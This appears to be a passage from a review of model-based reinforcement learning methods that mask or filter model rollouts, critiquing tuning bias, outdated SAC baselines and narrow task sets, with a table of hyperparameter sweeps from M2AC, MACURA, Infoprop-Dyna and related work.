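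Choosing settings and reporting results from the same runs biases the results upward. If 18 combinations of settings all perform equally well, and a designer averages five runs of each and picks the best, the winner's average will typically be about 0.8 single-run standard deviations above its true performance. This bias favours whichever method had more combinations to choose from. Running the chosen settings again with new random seeds removes it.

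The results also depend on the baseline. In the MACURA comparison, SAC used networks of 256 units and made one update per real step, while MACURA's agent used networks of 1,024 or 2,048 units and made up to 60 updates. Some of that difference is fair, since a model-free agent usually learns poorly with so many updates on so little data. But newer model-free agents with larger, better-regularised networks learn far faster than SAC, as BRO and SimbaV2 did on the hardest Control Suite tasks in the WIMLE comparison. By 2026, beating SAC was no longer good evidence that a learned model with a mask is worth the extra computation. The M2AC, MACURA and Infoprop-Dyna benchmarks include none of these newer agents.

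The tasks in the masking benchmarks are also few and closely related. MACURA's five tasks all involve simulated walking or running robots, and MBPO's developers had already tuned its schedules on the same robots.

The table below lists the main settings that these experiments varied.

| Setting | Values tested | Tasks and runs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2AC: masking rate | Several, including 0.25 and 0.9 | Noisy HalfCheetah | Only 0.9 with long rollouts lowered returns |
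| M2AC: penalty α | 0, 0.001 and 0.01 | Noisy HalfCheetah | 0.001 was best |
| M2AC: maximum rollout length | 1, 4, 7 and 10 | Four MuJoCo tasks, 7 runs; two noisy tasks at three noise levels, 10 runs | Returns held up except on noisy Walker2d |
| M2AC, reimplemented: agent settings | Separate settings with and without action noise | Five MuJoCo tasks, 5 runs | Each group was unstable in the other condition |
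| MACURA: scaling factor ξ | Low to high | Humanoid, 5 runs | Stable in the middle, unstable at both ends |
| MACURA: fixed threshold κ | 150 and 300 | Humanoid, 5 runs | Both unstable, at different stages |
| MBPO and M2AC: updates per real step | 30 and 40 | Walker2d, 5 runs | 40 did not give stable learning |
| Infoprop-Dyna: quantile for λ₁ | 0.97, 0.99 and 0.9999 | Hopper | Stricter filters were less stable without layer normalisation |
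| Liu's rollout filter: number of networks | 3, 5, 7 and 10 | CARLA, 5 runs | Five beat three; more did not help |
| Liu's rollout filter: β and τ | Only 2 and 0.25 | CARLA, Control Suite, Atari and MemoryMaze, 5 runs | No sweep |
| MOPO and MOBILE: penalty and rollout length | 0.1 to 5; 1, 5 and 10 steps | Offline benchmarks | Best pair picked for each environment |
| Offline penalties: type, number of networks, rollout length | Joint search by Bayesian optimisation | Offline benchmarks | Best settings far from the hand-tuned ones |
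| MBPO's model: rescaled targets, direct prediction | All four combinations | Seven Control Suite tasks, 3 runs | Strong results only with both, on five tasks |
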